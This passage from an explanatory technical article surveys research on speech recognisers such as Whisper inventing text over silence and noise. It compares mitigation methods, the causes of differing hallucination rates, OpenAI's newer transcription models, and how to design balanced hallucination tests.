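| Spoken phrases recovered | 69.8% | 51.1% | 82.7% |
| Word error rate, English audiobooks | 3.5% | 4.1% | 4.1% |
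| Average character error rate, 58 languages | 30.5% | 68.0% | 39.8% |

This pair is one of the two exceptions, in which the model without the phrases was quieter. The chosen model's error rate on audiobooks is also slightly above the 4.0% limit that Zolkepli elsewhere requires for practical use. The choice is still reasonable, since the quieter model missed about half of the spoken phrases.

The room-noise test has only 42 clips, so the fall from 61.9% to 2.4% means 26 clips fell to one. The voice-free recordings were chosen because a Whisper model had already failed on them, which is why the original model's rate is almost 100%. The 47.8% is therefore the share of known failures that remained, and the rate on ordinary background noise could be much lower.

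Each setting ran with a single random seed, so chance could easily affect one pair, but it is unlikely to explain why 31 of 33 results went in the same direction. All 66 models also got worse at other languages, with a higher average character error rate across the 58 languages than the original model. The best model's rate was 38.1%. Training lasted only 1,000 steps, and Zolkepli leaves open whether longer training would reverse the damage.

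Adding the phrases also lowered the share of empty transcripts in the training data. By the formula above, that should have made the models more likely to write something over noise. Instead they became less likely to do so, which is good evidence that they had got better at telling speech from noise. But the new clips also added speech in dozens of languages, so the experiment does not show that the phrases themselves were responsible. A third set of runs with the same number of ordinary sentences would separate the two effects. The recovery scores may also be too high, since the training and test recordings came from the same phrase list and the same synthesisers.

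How well a model learned to stop inventing text also depended on which weights were trained. When the data included the spoken phrases, models invented text less often in all 15 comparisons if the feed-forward layers, which process each token's representation separately, were trained along with the attention layers. Without the phrases, training the feed-forward layers as well made no clear difference. Models with only their attention layers trained still invented text for at least 76% of the voice-free clips. This seems to conflict with Calm-Whisper, which changed only attention heads, but the two used different recordings, and nobody has run both methods on the same ones.

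### Editing the model's internal state

Whisper appears to encode the difference between speech and noise even when its output doesn't reflect it. *Beyond Transcription* (2025) found that a simple classifier could separate the two using the decoder's internal state, although the model wrote confident text for both.

Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala use this state to reduce inventions without changing any weights. They ran Whisper on 1,200 everyday sounds and recorded the hidden state, a long list of numbers, at one layer of the decoder. They subtracted the states for clips that the model correctly left blank from the states for clips over which it invented text, and found the few directions that account for most of the difference. In use, they remove those directions from the hidden state h:

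h′ = h − α (hBᵀ)B

The rows of B are the directions, and α sets how much to remove. With h = (3, 4), the single direction (1, 0) and α = 1, the result is (0, 4). Removing the directions raises the probability of Whisper's no-speech token, so the model's own filter rejects more clips. A gated version makes the change only if the original no-speech probability is at least 5%. The results below are for large-v3, averaged over three collections of sounds, with separate figures for easier and harder audiobooks.

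| Version | Sounds with invented text | Speech clips rejected | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.2% | 0.04% / 0% | 4.1% / 5.9% |
| Gated | 4.1% | 2.9% / 1.4% | 6.2% / 6.6% |
| Always on | 0.9% | 10.5% / 11.5% | 13.0% / 13.1% |

With the medium-sized Whisper, even the gated version rejected 10% of the harder speech clips. With large-v3, the voice detector in WhisperX left almost as few hallucinations as the gated version and rejected no audiobook clips. Projection therefore makes most sense where a separate detector is impractical. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala point out that software could flag rejected clips for a second transcription or a human check instead of discarding them.

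### Raising the score for stopping

A simpler change is to add a constant to the end-of-text marker's score before the model chooses its first token. Adding 5 multiplies the marker's odds by about 148. The scores below are invented.

| Clip | Best word | Marker | Marker plus 5 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 6 | 3 | 8 | Correctly blank |
| Clear speech | 15 | 1 | 6 | Still transcribed |
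| Faint speech | 7 | 3 | 8 | Speech lost |

In Borodin and colleagues' tests of Whisper large-v3, the no-speech marker scored higher on a random non-speech clip than on a random speech clip 99.9% of the time. But even on non-speech clips, a word usually scored higher than the marker. For Whisper small, the marker scored higher on the non-speech clip only 83.5% of the time, so adding a constant to its score large enough to stop the model from transcribing noise will also make it miss some speech.

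They measured that loss with Whisper small on 300 clips without speech and 300 with speech, none of which came from recordings used to develop the methods.

| Version of Whisper small | Invented words per minute of non-speech | Lost words per minute of speech |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.5 | 1.6 |
| Marker plus 5 | 10.1 | 17.6 |
| Marker plus 6 | 6.4 | 34.6 |
| Marker's weights retrained | 4.3 | 33.0 |

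To compare them, Borodin and colleagues add the number of invented words to κ times the number of lost words, where κ is the relative weight of a lost word. Adding 5 gives the lowest total when κ is 0.5 or 1, and the original model gives the lowest when κ is 2 or more. Based on the table, the two totals are equal when κ is about 1.4. The weight should also reflect how much of the audio is speech. In a meeting with nine minutes of talk for every minute of silence, adding 5 would be worthwhile only if losing a word mattered much less than inventing one.

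The version with retrained weights also lost speech unevenly, writing nothing for 8.0% of clean speech clips, 38.7% of accented clips and 42.7% of clips with loud background noise.

The effect on word error rate varied widely among other recognisers. Raising the marker's score in a Canary model cut the share of non-speech clips with invented words from 79.3% to zero without increasing the word error rate. In OWSM, an open recogniser modelled on Whisper, the share fell from 90.7% to 1.3%, but the word error rate rose from 8.2% to 20.9%.

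### Why published rates differ so much

The rates in the next table, all for Whisper large-v3, range from 40% to 100%, partly because the studies count different things.

| Study | Audio | What counts as an invention | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | City noises | Any output | 99.97% |
| Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | The same city noises | Any text left after the no-speech filter | 76.08% |
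| Zolkepli | Room noise | Any output, even a full stop | 100% |
| Zolkepli | The same room noise | Words | 61.9% |
| Barański and colleagues | 301,317 mixed recordings | Letters or numbers | 40.3% |

The no-speech filter can have an even larger effect than the table suggests. Without it, Whisper small output words for 96.2% of the non-speech clips in Borodin and colleagues' development set. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala used the filter and found text for 12% to 24% of clips, depending on the collection. Two of their three collections also contributed to Borodin and colleagues' set.

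The rate of invented text depends on the filter's threshold. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala report that the medium-sized Whisper produced invented text for 13% of sounds when the filter rejected clips with a no-speech probability above 40%. The rate was 29% at the default threshold of 60%, and 43% at 70%. The lowest threshold rejected only 0.8% of audiobook clips in this test, a far smaller loss than projection caused in the same model.

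The search method also has an effect. Barański and colleagues added noises to speech recordings and detected invented or repeating text in 19.5% of the transcripts with greedy decoding and 28.2% when the search kept five candidates.

Clip length may explain part of their low overall rate, because most of their 301,317 recordings came from AudioSet, a collection of ten-second YouTube clips. When they cut or repeated 200 noises to make clips of several lengths, Whisper invented text for 11.6% of the ten-second clips, compared with 52.1% of the one-second clips and 62.3% of the thirty-second clips.

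### OpenAI's newer transcription models

OpenAI says its newer models hallucinate less but has published little that others could check. *Introducing next-generation audio models in the API* (2025) credits reinforcement learning with reducing hallucination in GPT-4o-transcribe, Whisper's successor in OpenAI's paid service, but gives no hallucination rate.

The only figures for silence came in December 2025, for a new version of the smaller GPT-4o-mini-transcribe. *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) describes an internal test with background noise and recordings that included silence. The new version produced about 90% fewer hallucinations than Whisper v2 and about 70% fewer than earlier GPT-4o-transcribe models. These figures imply that the earlier models hallucinated about a third as much as Whisper v2. OpenAI did not publish the starting rate, so the 90% reduction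 could be a fall from 60% of clips to 6%, or from 10% to 1%. It also did not publish how much real speech the new version missed.

Missed speech is a real possibility. *AHELM* (2025), an independent evaluation of audio models, found that the earlier GPT-4o transcription models often left transcripts of sitcom dialogue incomplete. The clips may contain long pauses, so the models may have stopped too early. The evaluation came out before the December version.

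In July 2026, OpenAI replaced these models with GPT-Transcribe for finished recordings and GPT-Live-Transcribe for live audio. Its announcement, *GPT-Live-Transcribe and GPT-Transcribe*, gives error rates only for speech. On 22 languages of Common Voice, the live model's error rate was 19.70%, compared with 20.33% for its predecessor, GPT-Realtime-Whisper. The Decoder's *GPT Transcribe improves on its predecessor* reports that the independent tester Artificial Analysis measured a word error rate of 3.31% for GPT-Transcribe, also on speech.

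Users of the new models can supply keywords they expect in a recording, which creates another way for unspoken words to enter a transcript. OpenAI's *Migrate from Whisper to GPT-Transcribe and GPT-Live-Transcribe* (2026) advises customers to check that transcripts don't contain keywords nobody said, and to test how the service handles empty audio.

### Testing both kinds of input

A model that never writes anything gets a perfect score on a test made up only of silence. Similarly, when a test asks what is present in a recording, a model can do well on one half of the questions by always giving the same answer.

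In *HalluAudio*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked nine models that can discuss audio whether a recording contained a particular sound. The sound was present for some questions and absent for others. The table shows the share of correct answers for five of the models, with the average of the two columns added.

| Model | Sound present | Sound absent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 88.0% | 98.2% | 93.1% |
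| Step-Audio-2 | 99.2% | 62.7% | 80.9% |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 95.4% | 39.8% | 67.6% |
| Kimi-Audio | 93.6% | 6.4% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.1% | 78.2% | 44.2% |

Kimi-Audio's average is what a model would get by answering "yes" every time, even though its score in the first column looks excellent. Gemini 2.5 Flash did badly partly because it often refused to answer. Newer models have since replaced several of these, so the figures are more useful for learning how to test models than for judging the current state of the technology.

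The wording of a question may also encourage a model to invent an answer. Zhao and colleagues played the models noise and asked what the speaker says, which implies that somebody is speaking. GPT-4o-Audio answered correctly 6.0% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 2.1% of the time. But *MECAT* (2025) shows model outputs for two clips without speech, and Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly reported no speech in either, while Qwen2.5-Omni reported the sentence "I'm gonna be a daddy". Two clips are too few to support a firm conclusion, but the contrast between Gemini's results suggests that a fair test should include neutral questions.

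The same trade-off appears in translation when the source contains no message. Borodin and colleagues gave translation models empty lines, strings of punctuation and random characters, then raised the score of the end marker. NLLB, a model that covers 200 languages, produced words for 27.5% of these inputs before the change and 1.0% after it. Translations of real sentences became shorter, and their quality score dropped from 83.4 to 80.9.

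Half of POPE's questions are about objects that are in the picture and half are about objects that are not, so a model can't do well by always denying that it sees something. It could do well that way on DatologyAI's 15 questions, which are all about missing things. Nguyen and colleagues guarded against the same problem in captioning by also rewarding correct mentions.
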